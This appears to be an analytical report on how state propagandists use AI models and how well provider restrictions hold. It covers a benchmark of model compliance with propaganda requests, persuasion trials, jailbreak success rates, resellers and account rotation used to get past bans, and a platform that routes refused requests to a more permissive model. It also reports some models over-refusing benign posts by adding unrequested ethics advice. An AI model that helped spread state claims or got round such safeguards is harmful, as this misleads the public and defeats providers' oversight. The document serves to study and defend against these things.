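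Each of 17 models receives every claim in four requests. The simplest asks for a social media post, while the most elaborate tells the model to act as a news influencer or advocacy campaigner. None of the requests mentions the claim's origin or whether it is true. Another model, Mistral Small 3.1, grades the answers. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim without weakening it or makes it more harmful, but not if it refuses, leaves out the claim or removes most of the harmful content. The "integrity score" is the percentage of answers that do not comply.

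The grader agreed with human labels on compliance 92.3% of the time. On 26 July 2026, integrity scores ran from 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral. Grading errors in about one answer in 13 could change the order of models with similar scores, but they cannot explain the overall range. The table shows the opposite measure, the percentage of answers that complied, and the results of two control tests.

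| Model | Weights | State claims | Benign claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 9.0 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 10.0 | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 13.2 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 25.3 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 44.5 | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 49.1 | 96 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 53.6 | 97 | 82 |
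| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 61.7 | 96 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 63.8 | 98 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Closed | 65.7 | 100 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 66.5 | 91 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 66.6 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 75.6 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 78.3 | 97 | 97 |
| Ministral 3B | Open | 87.9 | 95 | 94 |
| Ministral 8B | Open | 88.6 | 97 | 98 |
| Ministral 14B | Open | 90.7 | 96 | 98 |

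The eight closed models complied 39% of the time on average, and the nine open ones 71%. Without Mistral's three small models, the open models' average falls to 62%. The developer seems to matter more than whether the weights are public. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied less often than any of OpenAI's or Google's models, while Google's closed Gemini models complied about as often as DeepSeek and Llama.

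The models' answers also differed in ways that compliance rates don't measure. The Ministral models made the claim worse in over 60% of their answers, for instance by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but it never made the claim worse and toned it down in 35% of answers. Its compliance rate was 44.5%, and it questioned the claim in 62.5% of answers. These figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% of its answers must have both repeated the claim and questioned it, and a propagandist could use such a post after deleting a sentence.

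Models complied most often with the plain request for a post, so the more elaborate disguises did not help on average. All the requests were in English, and models may behave differently in other languages.

### What the control tests add

A model might refuse state propaganda because it avoids politics in general. To check this, Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. Most models wrote nearly all of them, but Anthropic's models wrote only 70% to 72%. Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the grader counted as weakening the claim. Part of Haiku's high integrity score therefore reflects general caution.

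Every model wrote at least 70% of the benign posts, which are closer to routine newsroom work than the harmful claims are. Even the most resistant hosted model would therefore help with much of a state broadcaster's daily work.

The second control used 50 well-documented claims that China's government dislikes, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Compared with the benign claims, compliance fell by 78 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 64 for Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 7 for GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with DeepSeek refusing 90% of English requests about China and 11% of those about foreign countries.

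Some of the Chinese models' resistance to state propaganda may therefore be censorship of sensitive subjects. Such censorship would do little to hinder a Russian propagandist writing about Ukraine. It could even hinder a Chinese propagandist attacking a dissident, if the model avoided the subject whatever the user's opinion.

### Why open models are less resistant than their scores

The benchmark tested open-weight models as supplied by a hosting service. Someone who runs the same model on their own machine can usually get it to do more.

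A propagandist who runs an open model himself can repeat a request without risking an account. If a model complied with a quarter of requests and each attempt were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse some claims every time, but retrying should still help. It should also help on a hosted model, although repeated refusals there may attract an investigator.

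Some safeguards also run only on the host's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model does not include them. In the China test, one such safeguard, Moonshot's filter, blocked 55 of 200 requests before Kimi K3 could answer, and the benchmark counted these as refusals. Kimi's 25% compliance rate on state claims may underestimate the rate for a self-hosted copy, if the filter also blocked some of those requests.

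The user can also alter the model or download an uncensored copy. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) cites a survey of more than 8,000 repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The survey found a growing number of models deliberately modified to undermine their safety training. The original model's score is very weak evidence of how such a copy would behave.

Retraining a model, even for an innocent purpose, can change how it handles propaganda, so developers cannot assume it will stay as resistant as it was. Kamińska and Klynina compared Google's Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had adapted for regional languages. They asked each model how likely the factual and the Kremlin positions were on ten disputes about Ukraine. In detailed Russian prompts, the original gave the factual position an average probability of 70%. A version adapted for Ukrainian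 gave it 50.5%, and one adapted for Russian gave it 78%. The experiment covered only ten disputes and did not ask the models to write propaganda.

Open models do not have to start out weaker. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) found Llama models harder to trick into producing disinformation than OpenAI's GPT models.

Hosted models' scores can also be too optimistic because users find jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a refusal. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, jailbreaks in English eventually overcame 8% of the initial refusals by Claude Opus 4.7, 64% of those by GPT-5.5 and 88% of those by DeepSeek. The provider of a hosted model can at least see these attempts, fix the weakness and ban the user.

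A propagandist can also choose the open model that suits him best, so the lowest scores matter more than the average. Ministral 14B complied with 91% of requests without any alteration. Several larger open models also complied with most requests, and he could use one of those if he needed better writing.

### A fake news site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a fake American news site run by a Russian operation, and CopyCop's sites later used the same methods. Researchers were able to compare its output before and after it adopted AI, which is rarely possible with a propaganda outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023, which the researchers had downloaded before the BBC exposed it that December.

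Until 20 September, the operators copied articles from other outlets, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. They changed little except the name of the source. From then on, they used a model to rewrite articles taken largely from Fox News and Russian state media. An article from the first day carried a notice that it had been "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

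After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier, busier period. Wack and colleagues used that period for comparison because the operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The timing suggests that AI helped, but the operators may have made other changes at the same time, and the study had no similar site without AI for comparison. Copying and pasting was already quick, so faster writing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Notes the model left in some articles show that the operators also used it to score source articles for importance. Automating the selection of articles may have saved as much time as automating the writing.

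DC Weekly averaged roughly 660 articles a week over the eight months. At its height around the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week with a team of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. But the agency's staff produced memes, comments and fake personas for 470 pages, accounts and groups, which is much harder than filling one website. DC Weekly also published many of its articles before it used AI, so the comparison mostly shows how little effort it took to fill a fake newspaper even without AI.

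The site's subjects also changed. A classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 for mentions of guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The switch to Fox News might explain these increases, but greater coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel does not.

Wack and colleagues also report that the articles became more diverse. Their measure, the average entropy of each article's topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This entropy reflects how evenly a typical article is spread across topics, so the rise is weak evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

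To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Participants rated their agreement with the article's main argument from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement compared with a baseline. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

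With only ten articles from each period, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the AI versions were about as persuasive as copies of work by partisan writers and state journalists. The operators could publish more without an obvious loss of persuasiveness.

### Political personas on a home computer

DC Weekly apparently used a hosted model. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models that run on ordinary hardware could play political characters in online arguments. He used three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters and Gemini Nano, a small model that Google builds into Chrome.

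Each model played eight characters, such as a sarcastic far-right man or woman and an empathetic moderate. The models responded to 180 discussions on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They either answered the original post or argued with the reply that the original poster had found most convincing, producing 11,520 replies in total.

None of the replies was a refusal. A model graded how well they fitted their characters on a scale of 1 to 5, and the median was between 4.1 and 4.3. The choice of character mattered more than the choice of model. Language also became stronger when the characters argued with another person's reply, and the share of replies by far-left and far-right characters that the grader considered extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

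The models followed some simple instructions badly. Replies were supposed to be about 300 characters long, but when answering an original post, the models came within 20% of that length only 3% to 25% of the time.

One of the models being tested graded the replies, and no person rated them. The scores therefore show that a small model could recognise the requested character in the text, not that Reddit users would have believed in it. The absence of refusals is also less striking because Olejnik asked for opinions on debatable questions, whereas InfoOps Bench asked for posts spreading harmful allegations.

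Olejnik argues that governments should rely less on restricting models and more on detecting coordinated accounts. His experiment supports relying less on restrictions, because it shows that small models can produce on-message replies without an AI provider. It gives less support to his proposed detection method, which looks for accounts whose views and style are suspiciously consistent. He did not compare the models with human users, and committed partisans can also be very consistent.

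He also suggested that covert operators would avoid hosted models because a provider could expose them. The cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have published show that many used hosted models anyway.

### Persuasion in conversation

The largest trials of AI persuasion measure how much people's views change when they discuss politics with a model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. The effect is the difference in average final ratings between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

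Larger models were more persuasive, and ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. But later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Models simply told to be persuasive had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to use facts and evidence. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

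These results are fairly good news for people who use open-weight models, because they can write the same instructions as anyone else. The researchers also tested how much extra training could improve a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the model CopyCop probably used. Its effect was initially around 6 points. The researchers then had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade, which raised the effect to about 9 points, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This closed roughly half of the gap between the small model and the best hosted model in the trials, a newer GPT-4o that reached 11.8 points.

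The second model, however, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI on 56,283 persuasive conversations. Someone limited to open models would need an open substitute for it and similar data on what had changed people's minds. Training Llama to imitate successful conversations does not require the second model, but it made no significant difference.

A propagandist with better hardware could use a larger open model instead. Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times as much computing power to train as the small version. On the study's trend for models with the same later training, that increase corresponds to a gain of about 3 points. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that models with greater general capability were more persuasive, so open models will probably become more persuasive as they improve.

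The newest large trial, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The models still out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also raised more money for charity than the canvassers did.

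Much of this advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it was only as persuasive as coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the trial, people and models that made more claims were more persuasive, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones.

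A self-hosted model can also write long replies quickly, so a propagandist could probably get some of this advantage without a hosted one. The 2026 trial did not measure how much, because all its AI persuaders were hosted models. The newer models tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) were also hosted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest effect among them.

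The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Propagandists rarely work under the conditions of these trials. Participants in the 2026 trial were paid and chatted for a median of 14 minutes, whereas most known operations publish posts and articles that people can scroll past. In the 2025 trials, a 200-word message from a model moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with 10 or 11 for a conversation with the same model, and even the people who read the message were paid for their attention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most earlier research concerned public policy and used British or American participants. The results may not apply to a Spanish-speaking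 reader of Sputnik or a listener in Bangui.

### Simulated campaigns

Researchers cannot ethically run a large covert campaign on real people, so some simulate one. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network in which language models play both the propagandists and the public. A manager sends private guidance to the propagandist accounts but never posts. These accounts study the population, develop, publish and share messages, and adapt to the results. The simulated civilians see posts in their feeds and can react or write their own.

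The main experiments simulated 10,000 civilians and 1,000 propagandists, all run on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. The researchers paired each main run with one that had the same population but no propagandists, and repeated the comparison 13 times. A larger run, with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 propagandists, tested whether the system could work at that scale.

Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in Russia. When a civilian encounters a post, a model rates whether it is relevant, which side it supports and how persuasive it is. A formula then multiplies the persuasiveness rating by the civilian's trust in the source, the model's confidence and several other factors, and changes the score accordingly. Compared with the runs without propagandists, the campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust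 in public institutions by 0.336.

All three results were statistically significant, but this only means that the simulator produced them consistently. Olejnik and colleagues chose its formula, including how far a persuasive post moves an attitude. Doubling that setting would have roughly doubled the effects, without any new evidence about people. The researchers state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

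The simulated platform was also an easy target. It had one propagandist for every ten civilians, and the propagandists' accounts reached about half the population. The experiment did not test whether those accounts could pass phone checks or avoid suspension on a real platform.

Simulations can still help researchers learn which assumptions matter, or practise detecting coordination when they know which accounts are fake. They can also challenge common beliefs, at least within the simulation. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage in spreading a message across several sources when exposure was equal. That study, too, warns that its findings concern AI agents, not human behaviour.

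### What a propagandist loses with open models

The losses below are estimates based on both these experiments and real cases, because none of these experiments gave the same propaganda job to one team with the best hosted model and another with the best open model.

| Task | Likely loss from using only open models |
|---|---|
| Translation | Small in major languages, uncertain in others |
| Articles and posts | Very small |
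| Planning and paperwork | Probably small, but hardly tested |
| Persuasive conversation | Moderate with a small model, less with a large one |
| Agents that run accounts | Probably the largest, but likely to shrink |

Translation is among the most valuable uses. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. They found that AI helped more with working across languages and formats and evading detection than with deceiving people. An open model is unlikely to refuse to translate an ordinary news item. CopyCop added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili after it moved to its own model, though nobody has published a comparison of the translation quality. Any loss of quality could be larger for the Iranian ministry's Malay or Urdu, since models often have less training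 material in such languages.

The evidence that open models are good enough is strongest for articles. In 2023, DC Weekly used a hosted model to rewrite articles, and the results compared well with the originals. Today's open models easily surpass that model. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) had GPT-4o and a locally run Llama 3.1 write propaganda articles from the same arguments. Most fake news sites need only passable text in large quantities.

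Planning is harder to assess because none of these experiments measured whether a model's plans worked. In IO Factory, Gemma produced messages and guidance for its simulated propagandists, but the success of both depended on the simulator's rules. A hosted model might give better advice about an unfamiliar country, but a careful operator might still prefer an open model because providers have often used paperwork to help identify users.

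In the 2025 conversation trials, a small open model was about 6 points behind the best hosted model without special training, and about 3 points behind with it. Larger open models probably do better, but the newest trials did not include any. A gap of a few points could matter to an operation that holds thousands of long conversations, but it would be hard to notice in one that mainly posts comments.

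An agent that runs an account has to write well, but it also has to remember what its character has said, use websites, recover from errors and keep going for weeks. Olejnik's experiment tested single replies, and IO Factory's agents worked on a platform built for them, so neither shows that an open model could do this reliably on X or Facebook. The best hosted models' advantage over open ones probably matters most here, because small errors add up over a long task and can expose an account. But open models are months behind, not years, and propagandists can make up for a weaker agent by having a person check its work.

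## Measurements of how well access restrictions hold

A restriction on a hosted model that fails to keep propagandists out may still delay them, make access more expensive, or expose them to investigators. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but mostly by studying scientists, programmers and Chinese AI companies.

To show that a restriction denies access, a researcher would have to estimate how many people in a blocked country use the model anyway and how many would use it if it were open to them. The best evidence of delay would be the time between a ban and the operator's next working account. Black-market prices and account lifespans would show how much a restriction raises costs. A researcher could measure exposure by counting the operators whose workarounds led investigators to them. Providers hold most of the data on delay and exposure and have published it only for individual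 cases.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers

The best-known attempt to measure how well access restrictions hold is *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024). The researchers looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientific papers from countries with and without legal access to it.

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journal publication. They counted a paper as lacking access only if all its authors were in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT.

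By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access. Over the whole period, through March 2024, use in blocked countries was 7.9 percentage points higher on the biology and medicine servers and 2.2 points higher on arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing. These figures account for each paper's field and month.

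Demand for ChatGPT is an obvious confounder. Many Chinese scientists write in a second language and have more to gain from a tool that polishes English, so they might have used it more without the block. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the blocked countries. This comparison partly addresses the language problem, but China and South Korea differ in many ways besides access to ChatGPT. Over 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the study provides little evidence about Russia or Iran.

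Some authors may also have used other models that write like ChatGPT. The researchers therefore looked separately at the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival, and found no significant difference between the two groups of countries. This is only weak evidence that the block failed, because there was little sign of ChatGPT use even in countries with access. On the biology servers, the classifier flagged roughly 2.6% of ordinary papers from those countries, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed. On arXiv, estimated use was 2.1 points lower in blocked countries, which could be chance or a real effect of the block.

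The study is good evidence that many Chinese scientists got past the block within months, but much weaker evidence that the block made no difference, since nobody knows how many would have used ChatGPT if it had been legal. Bao and colleagues point out that scientists may be more motivated than other workers to get around restrictions. State propagandists are probably motivated too, and their employers can help them.

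Later work on programmers suggests the opposite. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a similar method to 31 million functions (short blocks of code) that programmers had published on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI had written over 30% of new Python functions in the United States and 23% to 24% in France and Germany. Adoption in China and Russia was slower. India, where programmers had legal access to the American models, started late but caught up quickly from 2023.

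Effective blocks would produce this pattern, but so might other causes. Chinese programmers may have used Chinese models whose code the classifier recognised less well, or those who published on GitHub may not have been typical. Both studies may also be right, because polishing an abstract takes one request, which a scientist could make from a friend's account, while coding with AI takes steady access all day. A propagandist's needs are closer to the scientist's when translating a few articles a day and closer to the programmer's when running hundreds of automated accounts.

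Providers' statistics by country are little help in measuring how much use leaks past access restrictions. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) leaves out conversations that came through virtual private networks or hosting services, which are the ones that would show leakage. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and implies that some of those users were in China. That is plausible, but Singapore's wealth and its many technology companies could also explain the high use.

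### Resellers and foreign subsidiaries

Chinese users call a reseller of access to AI models a "transfer station". It holds accounts outside China, passes on its customers' requests as if they were its own, and takes payment in yuan. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that students, professors, hobbyists and technology workers use these services. Separate businesses supply the accounts, phone numbers and software, so when an AI provider bans one reseller, these suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Her account rests largely on informal conversations and public posts, so "within hours" is a rough estimate.

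Nobody has a good estimate of the market's size. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports, based on one occupant's account, that six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other models. The building is in a district full of universities and technology firms. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a claim that tens of thousands of such businesses exist nationwide, but does not explain where the number comes from.

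*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the published code of papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called commercial language models. In 21 of them (23%), the code sent requests to an unofficial reseller. The true share may be higher, because these researchers published their code under their own names.

Qian found resellers charging 70% to 90% less than Anthropic does, although a block would be expected to make access more expensive. They often charge one yuan, about 14 cents, for usage that officially costs a dollar. Some split one subscription among many customers or use accounts paid for with stolen cards. Others are thought to swap in a cheaper model or sell records of their customers' conversations. Even at these low prices, the restriction may therefore leave users with lower quality and less privacy.

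The payments company Ant gave employees Claude accounts through its Singapore business, and other Chinese firms used foreign subsidiaries with cloud services, according to The Free Press Journal's summary of the Financial Times' findings of July 2026. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* adds that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, let engineers claim personal subscriptions as expenses, according to five employees. These practices reportedly broke no American or Chinese law, but they breached Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers.

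Anthropic responded by looking for technical signs that a user was in China and by targeting resellers. It now tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so it can remove the accounts together. It can also require proof of identity from users who seem to be reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans those who do not provide it. Qian describes a trade in other people's identities that helps resellers pass these checks and often harms people in poorer countries.

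Enforcement makes access less reliable. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, users in China often report that Anthropic has suspended them without warning even though they had taken precautions. Enforcement can also make companies wary. Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that the tool contained hidden code for flagging users in China, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment to stop account abuse.

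### What resellers deliver

A propagandist who pays a reseller for Claude or ChatGPT may get a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, using a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of test questions. They compared the resellers' answers with those of the official services, and 11 of 24 combinations of reseller and model failed the test. Two of the resellers offered a supposed GPT-5 that looked more like a small Chinese open-weight model.

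The difference in quality could be large. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions on a medical exam correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprinting method is fairly reliable. In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. But the sample included only three resellers, and some tests used DeepSeek's models, which Chinese users can get legally.

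Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, ran a broader test with newer models. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers and compared the answers with official ones. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices gave noticeably different answers, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results changed, so a customer cannot rely on a single check for long.

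Some of the low prices were also misleading. For identical requests, five resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Suppose a reseller charges a tenth of the official price per token and a customer sends a 1,000-token request. The customer would pay 52% of the official price for the input if billed for 4,200 extra tokens, and about six times the official price if billed for 60,000 extra. Wu and colleagues confirmed that one reseller charged for the extra tokens. They tested from the United States and chose services with English websites and card payments, so the Chinese market may be better or worse.

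If a reseller secretly substituted a different model, it would hardly matter for rewriting news copy, but it could matter for writing well in a less common language. Unreliable access is also a problem for an operation that publishes every hour. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 resellers, four of which had closed by the time the study was published.

A reseller can also read everything that passes through it. In May 2026 Qian could not confirm that resellers systematically sold their customers' conversations, but Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought such records to train its models. If a propaganda office used a reseller to hide from Anthropic, its plans might therefore end up in another company's training data.

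### How much traffic got through

The largest measurements of model use despite access restrictions come from Anthropic's investigations of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and more than 23 million over the same months to Moonshot. It also attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. All five are Chinese companies that Anthropic's rules bar from using Claude.

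Propagandists need far fewer requests. A person making 50 a day would make 4,600 in those three months, so the traffic Anthropic ties to Alibaba could have served about 33,000 such people.

Anthropic caught some of this traffic as it happened. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the Alibaba-linked operators quickly moved to another group of accounts. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic accused them in mid-June, but Anthropic's count runs into July, so the campaign may have continued for weeks after the company knew about it.

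Such heavy use can be hard to notice because the operators sometimes spread it thinly. The last column of this table is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

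An account that makes six requests a day looks like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic could find the Moonshot network because thousands of accounts had something in common, a pattern that a propagandist with one account would not leave.

The totals are minimums because they include only traffic that Anthropic detected and attributed, so they don't measure what share of prohibited use Anthropic stopped. IANS reports that Anthropic's disclosure earlier in the year covered about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Comparing the two disclosures doesn't establish that more prohibited use is getting through, because they cover different periods and companies, and Anthropic's detection may have improved.

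Outsiders cannot check these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing rejected similar claims in an American intelligence advisory about six Chinese firms. The article quotes no reply from Alibaba, Moonshot or the other companies Anthropic named.

Some prohibited users apparently reached Claude without trying to. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. One of those customers was an IT operator handling data from an agency tied to Russia's Defence Ministry, who exposed working passwords for a government database. Another was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Both had chosen a Chinese model, but an American company read their requests.

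Resellers hide who their customers are, but the provider can usually still read the requests. Anthropic found a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and could tell from the requests that one of them was drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory. Providers may also be able to detect propagandists this way, since several in earlier cases revealed themselves through what they wrote.

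Tighter restrictions seem to have held better. Anthropic saw no attempts by the Chinese labs to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking capabilities of Fable, a public model with stronger safeguards, but gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. Keeping a model from the public would do little against propagandists, because much weaker models are enough for their work.

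### Returning after a ban

Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, is the clearest case of a propaganda group returning after a ban. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had banned the operation. A year later, it reported banning more accounts, whose users were writing for websites that posed as the same news outlets as before. They also wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites.

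The operation had used AI-generated images unusually heavily, but now used OpenAI's models mostly for text. According to the French agency VIGINUM, the use of images fell when OpenAI and Meta published reports. Publicity may have made the operators more careful, or they may have preferred video. They had ChatGPT write scripts, then used other companies' tools to make videos of an artificial newsreader.

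One of these videos dates from January 2025, so the operation had either resumed within about three months of OpenAI's first report or never stopped. The case is good evidence that a ban did not end the operation, but poor evidence of how long the ban delayed it, because OpenAI does not say when the users regained access to ChatGPT. The newsreader's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely. The ban probably does not explain this small audience, because the operation's audience was also small before the ban.

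A man in Bangladesh with no known state support rotated through 29 Claude accounts. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, an average of at least 50 headlines and 10 stories per account. He switched accounts partly to get around usage limits, and Anthropic does not say how many it had closed, so the number of bans is unknown. Still, one person was able to keep getting new accounts, and a ministry could presumably get more.

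Anthropic gives a better measurement of delay from a case unrelated to propaganda. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in blocked regions access to Claude. The operator was back within days. Within weeks he was using new identities and had changed the platform to send a more permissive model the requests Claude would refuse, so his customers did not have to look for an alternative themselves.

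Operators also keep what they received from a model before they were banned. The Next Web describes a consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account. A propaganda office that loses its account likewise keeps its manuals, personas and plans.

When banned operators return, investigators get another chance to find them. After OpenAI told Anthropic that previously banned users had returned to ChatGPT, Anthropic discovered a Kenyan marketer who wrote political tweets.

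### What a shorter account life costs

Bans may do little to raise the cost of propaganda. Suppose an account costs $50, including a phone number and a subscription, and lasts 20 days before the provider closes it, or $2.50 a day. Even if the provider finds such accounts twice as quickly, each lasts 10 days and costs $5 a day.

Suppose also that the propagandist pays a writer $30 a day and that the model lets one writer do the work of two, saving him $30 a day in wages. The provider's improvement reduces his net saving from $27.50 to $25 a day. Hiring a second writer would be cheaper only if the provider closed each account in less than two days.

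He would probably switch to an open-weight model before that. The table uses an assumed price of $2,000 for a machine that can run one, and leaves out electricity and maintenance.

| Account lasts | Cost per day | Share of the writer's wage | Months until the machine is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $2.50 | 8% | 27 |
| 10 days | $5 | 17% | 13 |
| 2 days | $25 | 83% | 3 |

All these prices are invented, and real ones vary widely. The increase would matter much more to an operation that needs hundreds of accounts at once. Setting up a new account also takes time, but if it took the writer two hours, that would add only $7.50 to the cost of each account.

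Closing accounts sooner may be more useful for identifying the propagandist. He needs about 18 accounts a year if each lasts 20 days, and about 36 if each lasts 10. Each time he registers, he could make a mistake, such as reusing a payment card. If each registration carried an independent 2% chance of identifying him, his chance of being identified within a year would rise from about 30% to 52%. He would avoid that risk if he ran an open model on his own machine.

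## The dispute over export controls on model weights

A provider can ban a propagandist, but it can't stop him from running an open-weight model on his own machine, so some people want governments to control the models themselves. American export rules mostly don't cover published weights. China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, has drafted controls that exempt anything already public. Governments may be able to delay better open models, but they can't recall published models that already write adequate propaganda.

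### Why publishing a file frees it

BIS's export regulations cover software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The regulations stop covering an item once its owner publishes it. *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, defines this as making the item available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC, an American government laboratory, explains in *Publicly Available* that posting the item on a website open to everyone is enough.

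An American company that emails the weights of an unreleased model to an institute in Moscow has exported technology and may need a licence. If the company posts the same file on a public download site, export regulations no longer cover the file, and the institute can download it. Sanctions law would still forbid the company to help a blocked institute install the model, but most institutes could install it themselves.

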